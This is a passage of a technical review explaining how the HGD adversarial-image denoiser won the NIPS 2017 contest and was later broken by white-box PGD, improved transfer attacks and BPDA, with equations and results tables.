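### The same networks on both sides

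Most of the attacks in HGD's training set came from a small group of public networks, and leading teams in the attack tracks used many of the same networks. The table compares HGD's training set with three of the top four untargeted attacks, as Kurakin and colleagues describe them. It lists the Preferred Networks attack under the team name iwiwi.

| Network | HGD's training attacks | TSAIL's attack (1st) | Huang's attack (2nd) | iwiwi's attack (4th) |
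|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with three networks | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarial training with four networks | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Inception v4 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Inception-ResNet v2, ensemble adversarial training | yes | yes | yes | yes |
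| 101-layer ResNet | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Others | none | none | ResNet-50, Xception | ResNet-50, VGG-16 |

TSAIL's attack and HGD's training set share all eight networks on this list. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) describe the attack slightly differently in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, with a 152-layer ResNet in place of the 101-layer one, but at least seven of the eight match either way. The overlap is unsurprising because the two papers share several authors.

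The team's attack differed from the ones in HGD's training set by adding momentum, which carries over the direction of earlier steps:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)

The first line scales each new gradient to a standard size and adds it to the running total g. The team set μ to 1, so every earlier gradient kept its full weight. An ordinary iterative attack can fit quirks of the networks it is built on and then fail on others. Momentum makes the attack's direction steadier. In tests by Dong and colleagues, ten-step attacks built on Inception v3 alone fooled Inception v4 in 22.8% of cases without momentum and 48.8% with it.

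The overlap makes HGD's high average weaker evidence of robustness. Attackers who could not see the defenses had to build their examples on other models, most obviously public ones. TSAIL could anticipate this and train its denoisers on perturbations from those same networks. That was a sensible way to win, but it meant that HGD was tested on many attacks similar to those it had trained on. The team's own experiments had already shown that accuracy dropped when attacks came from a different group of networks.

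However, attacks built from networks in HGD's training set could still succeed. TSAIL's own attack counted toward the scores like any other, and it succeeded at least 13.6% of the time against every defense, so HGD scored at most 86.4% against it. Huang's attack was more effective than TSAIL's against the most resistant defenses, although five of the seven networks it used were also in HGD's training set. At each step, Huang averaged the gradient over several randomly distorted copies of the image, so that the perturbation would still work after small changes in position or shape. Huang kept two adversarially trained networks out of the attack, and at a budget of 16/255 the resulting examples fooled them 63% and 58% of the time.

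### The runners-up and the public network

The second-placed team, Xie and colleagues, resized each image to a random width and height of 310 to 330 pixels, placed it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame, and averaged the baseline network's predictions over 30 such versions. They reasoned that iterative attacks produce finely tuned perturbations, which a small change of scale or position would make ineffective.

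Berdibekov, who came fourth under the name erko, applied a 2-by-2 median filter and averaged the predictions of several adversarially trained networks. In Berdibekov's tests, an attack built on four such networks always fooled them without the filter, but only 39% of the time when the filter came first.

Many of the leading defenses relied on the network that Tramèr and colleagues had trained. In the first development round, that network ranked first of 70 defenses with an average of 95.3%, the same average with which HGD later won the final. The team then released the network publicly, so attackers could compute its gradients directly. In the final round it averaged 77.3% and placed 56th, and one attack reduced its accuracy to 1.9%. The final round also had new images and improved attacks, so the release was not the only change. But a defense's average clearly depended on who was attacking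 and what they knew, and HGD's makers had not released their denoisers before the final.

Tramèr and colleagues contrasted the winner HGD's worst-case score of 11.8% with the 53.6% that Moraes achieved by randomly perturbing each image before passing it to their network. They noted that Moraes's defense scored at least that well against every submitted attack, including those aimed directly at the released network, and argued that defenses with ensemble adversarial training did better in the worst case.

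The results only partly support this argument. Two of HGD's four classifiers had the same kind of training, and the baseline network on its own had the lowest worst-case score in the table. The random perturbation raised that score from 1.9% to 53.6% without measurably increasing the running time. It most likely worked because attackers had tuned their examples to the exact network they had downloaded, so a small unexpected change spoiled many of them. They could not adjust their attacks to Moraes's defense, so 53.6% is also only an upper bound on its robustness.

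## How was the winning denoiser broken?

Attackers broke HGD by treating the denoiser and the classifier as one network and running ordinary PGD on it. Researchers at DeepMind did this in February 2018, two months after the HGD paper appeared, and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0%. Two other researchers got the same result in April, using the Tsinghua team's own code and weights.

### One network, one gradient

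HGD's defended model is f(D(x)), in which the U-Net D subtracts its noise estimate from the image and f classifies the result. The U-Net consists of convolutions, rescaling steps, units that set negative values to zero, and smooth enlargement. Standard software can compute gradients through all of these. HGD is also deterministic, so the same image always produces the same output and gradient.

The chain rule gives the gradient that an attacker needs:

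∇ₓJ(D(x), y) = D′(x)ᵀ · g

Here g is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the denoised image. The matrix D′(x) contains the derivative of each value in the denoised image with respect to each value in the input. Because D(x) = x − d̂(x), D′(x) = I − d̂′(x), where I is the identity matrix. The I term gives the gradient a direct path back to the input pixels, alongside the path through the U-Net.

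Each step of PGD then becomes:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(D(xₜ), y)))

The only difference from an attack on the bare classifier is that D(xₜ) replaces xₜ inside the loss. Training HGD already involves most of the gradient calculation this requires. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and continues backpropagation to the input pixels.

HGD's training did not prepare it for such an attack, because it minimized the loss only over a fixed set of attacked images. Robustness to a white-box attacker would require a small value of

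max over δ of ‖f_l(D(x + δ)) − f_l(x)‖₁

for each image. The worst δ depends on D, so it changes whenever training changes the denoiser. Liao and colleagues made all their attacked images before training began, so none of the perturbations were aimed at the denoiser's own weaknesses.

### A two-pixel example

A toy model with two pixels shows how a purifier can erase one attack completely and still fail against another. The classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and chooses class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The purifier replaces both pixels with their mean. Pixel values are measured from mid-gray, so they can be negative. The original image is x = (0.03, 0.02), which belongs to class A, and the budget is ε = 0.03.

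The best way for an attacker to lower the bare classifier's score, 2x₁ − x₂, is to lower the first pixel by 0.03 and raise the second by 0.03. This gives (0, 0.05) and a score of −0.05, so the bare classifier now chooses class B. But the two changes cancel in the mean, which stays at 0.025. The purifier therefore passes on (0.025, 0.025), as it does for the original image, and the score is 0.025.

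With the purifier in place, the score of the whole system is

2 · (x₁ + x₂)/2 − (x₁ + x₂)/2 = (x₁ + x₂)/2

The whole system's gradient is (0.5, 0.5), whereas the bare classifier's is (2, −1). An attacker who uses the whole system's gradient will lower both pixels by 0.03, which reduces both the mean and the score to −0.005.

| Image | Pixel values | Score without purifier | Score with purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
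| Original | (0.03, 0.02) | 0.04 | 0.025 |
| Attack on the bare classifier | (0, 0.05) | −0.05 | 0.025 |
| Attack on the whole system | (0, −0.01) | 0.01 | −0.005 |

The attack that defeats the whole system would have failed against the classifier alone. Adding the purifier changed the direction in which an input must be perturbed to fool the system.

This purifier provides some protection. The bare classifier fails once ε exceeds about 0.013, while the whole system holds until ε exceeds 0.025. But testing only with attacks on the bare classifier would greatly exaggerate the benefit. Those attacks never change the mean, so the purifier would seem perfect even with a budget ten times as large.

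HGD is far more complicated than an average of two pixels, but it had been tested in the same way. Its attackers can also change many more values, since a photograph at Inception v3's usual input size has about 268,000.

### The two evaluations

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reported the DeepMind result in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They wanted to test the strongest available defense of each type, and their choices included the two highest-scoring entries in the NIPS contest.

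They first repeated the kind of test in the HGD paper, using perturbations built on the classifier without its denoiser. This attack had hardly any effect. HGD classified 75% of the images correctly at ε = 2/255, almost the same as the 76.2% that Liao and colleagues had reported for clean images with their default version.

The team then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Instead of the usual loss, the attack minimized the margin between the correct class and its closest rival:

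margin(x) = Z_y(x) − max over j ≠ y of Z_j(x)

Z_j(x) is the defended model's logit for class j, and a negative margin means the model has misclassified the image. Uesato and colleagues preferred this loss because logits respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in the image, which makes the search easier. They also replaced PGD's fixed-size steps with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each pixel value.

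The attack started from a random point within the budget and ran for up to 100 steps. It stopped early if the margin fell below −5, where the model gives some wrong class about 150 times the probability of the correct one. In many of the team's experiments, an attack took fewer than ten steps. The attack reduced HGD's accuracy to 0% on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, confirmed the result with a more standard attack. They ran unmodified PGD with the classifier's ordinary loss, at ε = 4/255, on the code and trained models that the Tsinghua team had released, and accuracy was again 0%. Because they used the released code and models, a poor reimplementation can't explain HGD's failure.

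Their note also reports a targeted attack, using randomly chosen wrong labels, that succeeded 100% of the time. The best targeted attack in the contest succeeded only 40.2% of the time. It had no access to the defenses, but was mostly allowed larger perturbations.

| | Uesato and colleagues | Athalye and Carlini |
|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2018 | April 2018 |
| Budget | 2/255 | 4/255 |
| Loss | Margin between logits | Cross-entropy, the classifier's ordinary loss |
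| Accuracy under an attack on the bare classifier | 75% | Not reported |
| Accuracy under an attack on the whole model | 0% | 0% |
| Targeted success | Not reported | 100% |

One evaluation used a perturbation budget of 2/255, half the smallest contest budget, and the other used 4/255, equal to the smallest contest budget. Larger budgets could not have helped the defense, because any perturbation that fits within 2/255 also fits within 16/255.

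Liao and colleagues had tested HGD at both 4/255 and 16/255, so Athalye and Carlini's description of 4/255 as stricter than the limits in the original papers is not quite right for HGD. The earlier test at 4/255 allows a direct comparison, and in it the default HGD scored 75.2% on the images that its makers called "white-box".

Neither evaluation gives separate results for a single denoiser and for the full contest entry, which had four denoiser-classifier pairs. The full entry may have been somewhat harder to attack, since two of its classifiers had received ensemble adversarial training. Uesato and colleagues say they deliberately tested each type of defense on its own, without extras such as an adversarially trained classifier.

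Averaging the four sets of logits does not block the attack, because the average is also differentiable. An attacker can compute its gradient by backpropagating through all four branches, which takes roughly four times as much computation as one branch.

HGD was an unusually easy target for a white-box attacker because its gradients were not masked and could be used directly to find adversarial examples. Pixel Deflection, the other defense that Athalye and Carlini broke in the same note, swaps pixels at random, so they had to work around a step with no usable gradient.

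### Measuring the gap

Uesato and colleagues introduced a measure called obscurity for the difference between how robust a model looks under a particular attack and how robust it really is. The measure starts from the adversarial risk, which is the average loss when every image receives its worst allowed perturbation:

L = average over (x, y) of [max over δ of ℓ(f(D(x + δ)), y)]

In their experiments, the loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a correct one, so L is the share of images that some perturbation within the budget can make the model misclassify. In place of the intractable maximum, researchers use a particular attack a, which turns each image x into an altered image a(x), and measure

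L̂(a) = average over (x, y) of ℓ(f(D(a(x))), y)

The obscurity of the model to that attack is the difference:

Obscurity(a) = L − L̂(a)

High obscurity means that the model has many adversarial examples that the attack fails to find. For HGD at 2/255, the model still got 75% of the images right under the attack on the bare classifier, so L̂ = 0.25. PGD on the whole model showed that L = 1. The obscurity was therefore 0.75, the largest that Uesato and colleagues reported among the five defenses they examined.

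For most defenses, researchers can only put a lower limit on how much of the apparent robustness came from obscurity, because a better attack might reveal further weaknesses. HGD is an exception because its accuracy under attack fell to 0%, and no attack could lower it further.

HGD's average contest score of 95.3% also overstated its robustness. Its true robust accuracy on the contest images was at most 11.8%, its worst-case score, which is 83.5 points lower.

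Obscurity depends on the attack as well as the model. HGD was highly obscured to attacks on the bare classifier but not at all to PGD on the whole model. Uesato and colleagues call a model transparent if some efficient attack can find nearly all of its adversarial examples, and HGD meets that definition. Its makers could have found the weakness by running a standard attack with the software they had used for training.

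A high score can come from a strong defense or a weak attack, and a defender needs to tell which before a better attack appears. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether the test would find adversarial examples if the model had any. An attack on the bare classifier may not, however long it runs, because it searches for the weaknesses of a different function. The two-pixel example shows this. HGD kept all of the undefended classifier's weights, and the attack still did not transfer.

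The 0% result is informative about HGD in particular because strong attacks don't reduce every defense to 0%. Uesato and colleagues also tested an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, at ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 47% under PGD. In case PGD had missed weaknesses, they then tried a search method that needs no gradients. The network's accuracy under that method was 51%, and the search succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. This is evidence, though not proof, that the network's true robust accuracy was near 47%.

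### A warning from 2014

The same attack on a purifier had appeared three years before HGD. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) trained autoencoders to remove adversarial perturbations from MNIST digits. They gave each autoencoder pairs of attacked and original images, and also trained it to return clean images unchanged.

The autoencoders prevented most of the errors caused by attacks designed against the classifiers alone. Without an autoencoder, the four classifiers in the study misclassified almost every attacked digit. An autoencoder trained on attacks against the same classifier reduced the error rate to less than 3%, and one trained on attacks against a different classifier reduced it to at most 9.2%.

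Gu and Rigazio then attacked each autoencoder and its classifier as a single network. Their attack searched for the smallest perturbation that would fool the network, with settings chosen so that it succeeded at least 99% of the time. They could therefore compare how much an attacker had to change the image with and without the autoencoder.

| Classifier | Error on old attacks, with autoencoder | Average distortion needed, classifier alone | Average distortion needed, autoencoder and classifier |
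|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 100 units per layer | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Fully connected, 200 units per layer | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder-based | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

In every case, fooling the combined network took only 40% to 59% as much distortion as fooling the classifier alone. The convolutional network, the most accurate of the four on clean digits, lost the most robustness.

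Gu and Rigazio also tried autoencoders trained to remove random noise, without any adversarial examples. These were nearly as good at cleaning up old attacks, and they had the same flaw when attacked together with the classifier. Gu and Rigazio conclude that an attacker can always backpropagate through a preprocessing step to find new adversarial examples. This isn't always true, because some steps have no useful gradient, but it does apply to HGD.

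One explanation in the paper is that the autoencoder was trained to restore images without information about how the classifier would use them, so it could have blind spots that mattered a great deal for classification. The paper's remedy was to train the whole network together, with a penalty on how strongly each layer responds to small changes. Attackers then needed 8% to 27% more distortion than against an ordinary network, but their attacks still succeeded every time.

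HGD's loss partly addressed this problem by taking the classifier's outputs into account, but the combined network was still not robust.

Uesato and colleagues note that their result echoes the one from 2014, but the resemblance is incomplete. The 2014 autoencoders made the MNIST classifiers easier to fool. An accuracy of 0% at 2/255 does not show whether HGD did the same to Inception v3 or made it slightly harder to fool. Answering that would require comparing the smallest perturbations that defeat Inception v3 with and without HGD.

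Liao and colleagues cited Gu and Rigazio's 2014 paper as earlier work on denoising autoencoders, with the stated reservation that MNIST, the dataset used in its experiments, is relatively simple. They did not discuss what happened when Gu and Rigazio attacked the autoencoder and classifier together.

### What happened to the claim of robustness

The HGD team knew that other researchers were examining its defense. Both evaluations thank Fangzhou Liao, the HGD paper's first author, for discussing it, and the DeepMind paper also thanks Ming Liang, the second author. The May 2018 version of the HGD paper appeared after both evaluations but cites neither. It still concludes that the method is "very robust against both white-box and black-box attacks". It keeps the footnote explaining that these "white-box" attacks were really oblivious, but anyone who read only the abstract or the conclusion would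 have missed it.

TSAIL's project page for the code also presents HGD as the contest winner and does not mention the attacks. The closest thing to a response from the team seems to be a passage in the March 2018 contest report, which team members wrote with the organizers and other contestants. In it, Kurakin and colleagues acknowledge that defenses based on preprocessing and denoising fail against white-box attackers who know about them, but add that these defenses can still work in practice when the attacker has no access to the model. They give HGD as their example.

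The original, broader claim still appears in a 2025 survey. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues write that HGD improves robustness to both white-box and black-box attacks and that it won the NIPS contest. Their entry on HGD mentions neither evaluation.

The survey gives HGD's best accuracy as 72.2% on ImageNet. This matches the HGD paper's result for its default version on black-box images with perturbations of 16/255, which were made by attacking a different network without knowledge of the denoiser. The survey also lists projected gradient descent (PGD) among the attacks that HGD covers, but the HGD paper tested only FGSM and its iterative form. The mistake may come from the paper's use of "PGD" to abbreviate its pixel guided denoiser. Both evaluations used projected gradient descent to reduce HGD's accuracy to 0%.

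## Did the denoiser hold against attackers who could not see it?

HGD resisted most transfer attacks until 2018. By 2019, attackers with no access to HGD could fool it on 83% to 96% of images with perturbations of up to 16/255, using only public, undefended networks. The white-box results had not settled whether HGD could resist such attackers, because a defense that fails when attackers have its weights may still be useful when they don't. Several of the researchers involved thought HGD was useful in that case.

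### The case for the defense

Liao and colleagues prioritized black-box attacks because they thought white-box attacks were less likely in practice. A company can keep its model on its own servers and let the public see only the results. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters an image file so that a social network's spam filter misses it. The spammer controls every pixel value but does not have the filter's weights.

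The contest was a reasonable test of a defense that attackers could not see, and HGD won it by a wide margin. Kurakin and colleagues considered the contest much closer to real security conditions than a test by a defense's own makers, though less conclusive than a proof.

Uesato and colleagues, who were the first to reduce HGD's accuracy to 0%, called much of the reported progress against white-box attacks illusory. But they named HGD and ensemble adversarial training as examples of progress against black-box attacks.

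### Does the attacker know about the denoiser?

Uesato and colleagues described an attacker who has no access to the model and does not know which defense it uses. Athalye and Carlini objected to the second condition. In their usage, a black-box attacker may know that a system uses HGD and lack only the exact parameters.

The HGD paper did not test an attacker who allowed for a defense but could not see it. Its "white-box" images came from oblivious attacks, which used knowledge of the classifier but ignored the denoiser, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Its black-box images came from attacks on a different classifier, Inception v4, again with no denoiser.

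Athalye and Carlini replied that security against oblivious attacks is not useful. Carlini and Wagner had defined the oblivious attacker only to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent, and many earlier defenses had passed that test. A serious attacker would consider that a defense might be present and look for a way around it.

They added that, in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks tend to fail against black-box ones too. They reported no black-box test of HGD, so in April 2018 this was a prediction. Researchers kept using HGD as a target in later work on transfer attacks, which tested the prediction.

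### A defense turned into an attack

One of the first improved attacks came from the team that had finished second to HGD. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018) reused the random resizing and padding from their own defense to keep iterative attacks from overfitting their source networks. At each step, the attack had a 40% chance of randomly resizing the image and padding it with zeros before computing the gradient, so the perturbation had to work on many versions of the image.

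The team attacked eight public networks at once, with perturbation limits drawn from the contest's range of 4/255 to 16/255. With momentum added, the attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average over six targets. That average is misleading because three of the targets were among those eight networks, and the attack fooled each of the three more than 92% of the time. It fooled the second- and third-placed contest defenses 69.8% and 64.4% of the time, but HGD only 20.0%. Without momentum, it fooled HGD slightly more often, 22.7% of the time.

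Xie and colleagues noted that denoising is very different from the resizing and padding in their attack. HGD's training probably helped as well, since its makers had generated training images from seven of the eight source networks. In the official contest results, which Xie and colleagues reprint, TSAIL's own momentum attack succeeded against HGD 13.6% of the time, the attack's lowest success rate against any defense.

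### Blurring the gradient

Three of the researchers who developed HGD then helped to break its resistance. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) mapped the parts of a picture that most influenced each model's decision. Ordinary networks relied on similar regions, while HGD and three other defenses relied on different ones. A perturbation tuned to an ordinary network can therefore miss the regions that matter to a defended model.

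To make the perturbation less dependent on exact position, the team looked for one that would work on many shifted copies of the image. The attack maximizes

Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · J(Tᵢⱼ(x′), y)

where x′ is the altered image, Tᵢⱼ shifts it by i pixels in one direction and j in the other, and the weight wᵢⱼ is smaller for larger shifts. With shifts of up to seven pixels each way there are 15 × 15 = 225 copies, and computing a gradient for each would be slow.

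Dong and colleagues avoided this by assuming that a slightly shifted image has almost the same gradient as the original. The gradient of the whole sum is then a weighted average of shifted copies of a single gradient. Computing that average amounts to blurring the gradient with a 15-by-15 grid of weights, W:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(W ∗ ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

The symbol ∗ stands for convolution, which applies the blur. An attacker can add this step to almost any gradient attack with little extra work.

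The derivation is less convincing than the results. To support the assumption, the team showed that the losses of four networks change smoothly when images shift by up to 10 pixels, but this does not test the gradients. If a network's loss did not depend on the image's position, its gradient would move with the image. Shifting the gradients back and averaging them would then give the original gradient with no blur.

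The method may work simply because blurring the gradient makes the perturbation coarser, and coarse perturbations may be harder for a denoiser to remove. Some contest attackers had already used smooth perturbations against smoothing defenses.

A later benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. Adding the blur to a momentum attack lowered its success rate against four of seven unfamiliar ordinary networks and hardly changed it against the other three. Against HGD, the blur raised the success rate from 17.9% to 25.4%.

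Dong and colleagues obtained much larger gains by attacking four ordinary networks together, none of them adversarially trained, with a budget of 16/255. Blurring raised the momentum attack's success against HGD from 38.6% to 73.3%, and the input-diversity attack's success from 57.7% to 82.6%. The 82.6% figure is close to the 82% average over all eight defenses in the study.

The team chose the type and size of the blur by measuring success against the defenses themselves, including HGD, which a real attacker might not be able to do. Success leveled off once the blur grid reached about 15 by 15, so the exact size mattered little beyond that. An attacker could also tune these settings on publicly available defenses.

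Later in 2019, Lin, Song and colleagues, in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, added two more ways to reduce overfitting. The first changes where a momentum attack computes its gradient. The attack first moves ahead in the direction of its accumulated momentum g:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α · μ · gₜ

It then computes the gradient at x̃ₜ, so it can correct its course earlier. The second averages the gradients from five copies of the image, with pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The copies get darker, but the networks' losses stay similar over much of this range, so the attacker gets some of the benefit of attacking several networks without training more of them.

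With both additions, the attack fooled HGD 96.1% of the time, more often than any of the other five defenses. The average across all six was 90.3%. The table shows how the attack's success rate against HGD rose.

| Attack | Tested by | Source networks | Budget | Success against HGD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Xie and colleagues | 8 | 4/255 to 16/255 | 14.9 |
| Momentum and input diversity | Xie and colleagues | 8 | 4/255 to 16/255 | 20.0 |
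| Momentum | Dong and colleagues | 4 | 16/255 | 38.6 |
| Input diversity | Dong and colleagues | 4 | 16/255 | 57.7 |
| Input diversity and blurring | Dong and colleagues | 4 | 16/255 | 82.6 |
| Input diversity and blurring | Lin and colleagues | 4 | 16/255 | 84.8 |
| The same, with look-ahead and darker copies | Lin and colleagues | 4 | 16/255 | 96.1 |

The 2018 and 2019 figures are not directly comparable. Xie and colleagues used the largest budget for only about a quarter of their images, which probably explains much of the difference between the two momentum results. The two 2019 studies used the same budget and similar source networks, and their results are close where they tested the same attack.

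### What happened to HGD's lead

HGD's rank among the eight defenses that Dong and colleagues tested in 2019 depended on the attack. It was the strongest against plain FGSM examples built on the four ordinary networks, with an error rate of 4.9%, but ranked in the middle against their best attack.

The contest's baseline network finished 18 points behind HGD, but attackers in the contest could use the baseline to build their examples. Dong and colleagues did not include it among their source networks. Their momentum attack fooled the baseline 32.8% of the time and HGD 38.6%, even though HGD's contest entry contained the baseline network as one of its four classifiers. At least part of HGD's lead in the contest therefore came from the attackers' access to the baseline.

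In 2019, Dong and colleagues grouped HGD with defenses that are not robust to white-box attacks but had seemed to resist transferred ones. They broke that resistance too, and concluded that current defenses "are far from real security". Their judgment was much harsher than the contest report's, and their team included half of HGD's authors.

### HGD in recent tests

Researchers were still using HGD as a target in 2026. The benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues shows how much its apparent strength depends on the attack. They built each attack on a single ordinary ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255. The next table gives success rates in percent against HGD, an undefended Inception v3, and an adversarially trained network.

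| Attack | HGD | Undefended Inception v3 | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 5.9 | 17.7 | 39.7 |
| Momentum | 17.9 | 37.4 | 40.6 |
| Input diversity | 42.0 | 57.1 | 41.4 |
| BFA | 78.0 | 84.8 | 44.6 |
| OPS | 98.1 | 98.7 | 60.9 |

BFA disrupts the internal features that a network uses to recognize objects. OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and perturbations of the image.

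Under OPS, HGD does worse than the adversarially trained network and hardly better than a network with no defense. A tester who used only the first two attacks would conclude that HGD was much safer than the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network has a high error rate even against weak attacks, probably because it misclassifies many clean images. But its error rate rises by only 21 percentage points from the weakest attack in the table to the strongest, compared with 92 points for HGD.

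Targeted attacks, which were weak in the 2017 contest, have also improved. In the 2026 benchmark, Learn to Transform, an attack that searches for the most useful image transformations at each step, made HGD give the attacker's chosen label 86.8% of the time. It succeeded only 0.2% of the time against the adversarially trained network.

A second 2026 study, *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues), reports similar results for several of the same attacks. BFA built on ResNet-50, for example, fooled HGD 77.4% of the time, within one percentage point of the benchmark's figure. The study's own attack adjusts the compressed representation of the picture inside an image-generating system instead of adjusting pixels directly, which leads to coarse perturbations that follow the objects in the image. It fooled HGD 91.3% to 99.4% of the time, depending on the source network.

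Those last figures overstate what the attack can do within the usual limit. Shaar and colleagues aimed for a budget of 16/255 but only penalized larger changes instead of clipping them. They report an average signal-to-noise ratio of 22.26 decibels for the ResNet-50 version. If no pixel value had changed by more than 16/255, the ratio could not have fallen below

20 · log₁₀(255/16) ≈ 24.05

The reported average corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255, so some of the images, and probably most, went over the limit.

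### What a black-box-only defense is worth

HGD did make some attacks harder. An attacker who runs a basic iterative attack on one ordinary downloaded network will rarely fool it, even at 16/255. A defense that stops careless attackers can be worth having if it barely lowers accuracy on clean images, and HGD lowered it by only about half a percentage point in its makers' tests.

However, stronger attacks quickly became easier to carry out. Blurring a gradient takes one extra operation, and both 2019 teams released their code. Wang and colleagues now maintain a public library of transfer attacks. Attackers no longer need the skill to invent a strong attack in order to use one, so a defender cannot assume that an attacker without access to the model will use weak methods.

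The successful transfer attacks also used less information than a real attacker might have. The attackers built their examples on ordinary classifiers and never attacked a copy of HGD. Someone who knew that a company used HGD could train a similar denoiser, attack it together with a classifier, and send the resulting images to the company. This would be practical because HGD needs little training data.

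There is some reason to expect such examples to transfer better to the company's denoiser, though the question remains open for HGD. A denoiser trained with one classifier protected a second classifier almost as well as the second's own denoiser did, which suggests that different HGDs learn similar corrections. Wang and colleagues report in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) that attacks on one purifier can transfer to others.

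An attacker who cannot see the denoiser may still be able to test images against it. In the spam example, a spammer can query the filter by posting an image and seeing whether it is removed. Neither the contest nor the later transfer studies allowed queries, so we can learn little from them about how HGD would fare against someone who queries a public service many times.

The strongest remaining argument for HGD is that the high success rates since 2019 all come from attacks with perturbations of 16/255 or more, which people can often see. When Shaar and colleagues showed eight participants a mixture of clean and altered pictures, the participants judged 91.5% of the clean pictures to be original, but only 11.5% and 19.2% of those from two conventional attacks that normally use a budget of 16/255. At 4/255, transfer attacks did much less damage in the HGD team's own tests, and the later studies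 do not report how their stronger attacks perform against HGD at that size.

How much a secret denoiser helps depends on who else looks at the image. If a person reviews each picture, an attacker may have to keep the changes small, and a secret denoiser could make that harder. A spammer can accept visible noise as long as readers understand the message. A company that wanted this limited protection would have to train its own denoiser, because anyone can download HGD's released weights and carry out the white-box attack.

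## Did other purifiers of the period do any better?

Most other purifiers did no better than HGD against attacks designed for them, although those attacks usually took more thought. Breaking HGD required only backpropagation through the denoiser. Many other purifiers published between 2017 and 2020 contained a step, such as rounding, a random choice or a long search, that left an attacker without a useful gradient. A defense could easily seem robust because gradient attacks failed against it.

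Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from a defense's design rather than from what a network learns in training. They studied nine defenses that had been accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Under the original papers' threat models, the team broke six of these completely and one partly.

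Four of the seven defenses that relied on obfuscated gradients cleaned the image before classifying it. The two defenses that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

### Steps with no gradient

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value less precisely, and this rounding can stop an attack. If every value is rounded down to a multiple of 16, values from 112 to 127 all become 112, so a slight change to a value of 120 has no effect and the gradient is zero. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can still change the output by raising the value to 128, but a zero gradient does not indicate which change would work. JPEG compression has the same effect because it rounds the numbers that describe an image's coarse and fine detail.

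Guo, Rana and colleagues tested both methods on ImageNet, along with cropping and rescaling, and proposed two more elaborate transformations. One drops random pixels and fills the gaps with a smoothing method called total variance minimization. The other, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. The strongest defense kept more than 60% accuracy under the team's attacks. The team attributed the failure of its white-box attacks largely to random choices the attacker could not see.

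Athalye and colleagues got around the rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). One step of the attack on f(D(x)) goes as follows:

1. Run the real purifier on the current image xₜ to get z = D(xₜ).
2. Run the classifier on z and compute the loss J(z, y).
3. Backpropagate through the classifier to get g, the gradient of the loss with respect to z.
4. Backpropagate g through a smooth function h that approximates D, instead of through D itself.
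5. Use the result as the gradient in an ordinary PGD step.

A purifier should return nearly the same picture it received, so the simplest choice for h is the identity function, h(x) = x. Step 4 then leaves g unchanged, and the attacker uses the approximation

∇ₓJ(D(x), y) ≈ ∇_z J(z, y), evaluated at z = D(x)

Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The real purifier still has to run in step 1. If the attacker used the identity there too, the calculation would no longer include the purifier, and the attack would be an oblivious one on the bare classifier. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both directions was completely ineffective against the purifier PixelDefend.

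They also averaged gradients over many random draws to attack the random transformations. Accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defense Guo and colleagues had proposed, at the smallest perturbation size those researchers had considered. Targeted attacks always succeeded.

Pixel Deflection, by Prakash and colleagues, replaces randomly chosen pixels with nearby ones and then denoises the result. Athalye and Carlini applied BPDA to the replacement step and reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% at ε = 4/255. Their targeted attack succeeded 97% of the time, although they counted a success only if the model gave the target label in nine out of ten runs.

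BPDA can fail if the stand-in is a poor match for the purifier, as with the toy purifier that replaces two pixels with their mean. With the identity as the stand-in, BPDA produces the bare classifier's gradient, (2, −1), which leads to the perturbation that the averaging cancels.

Real evaluations can go wrong in the same way. The BaRT defense applies many randomly chosen transformations in random order, and its developers tested it using PGD with approximate gradients. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) warns that this kind of test can give misleading results.

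### Random choices

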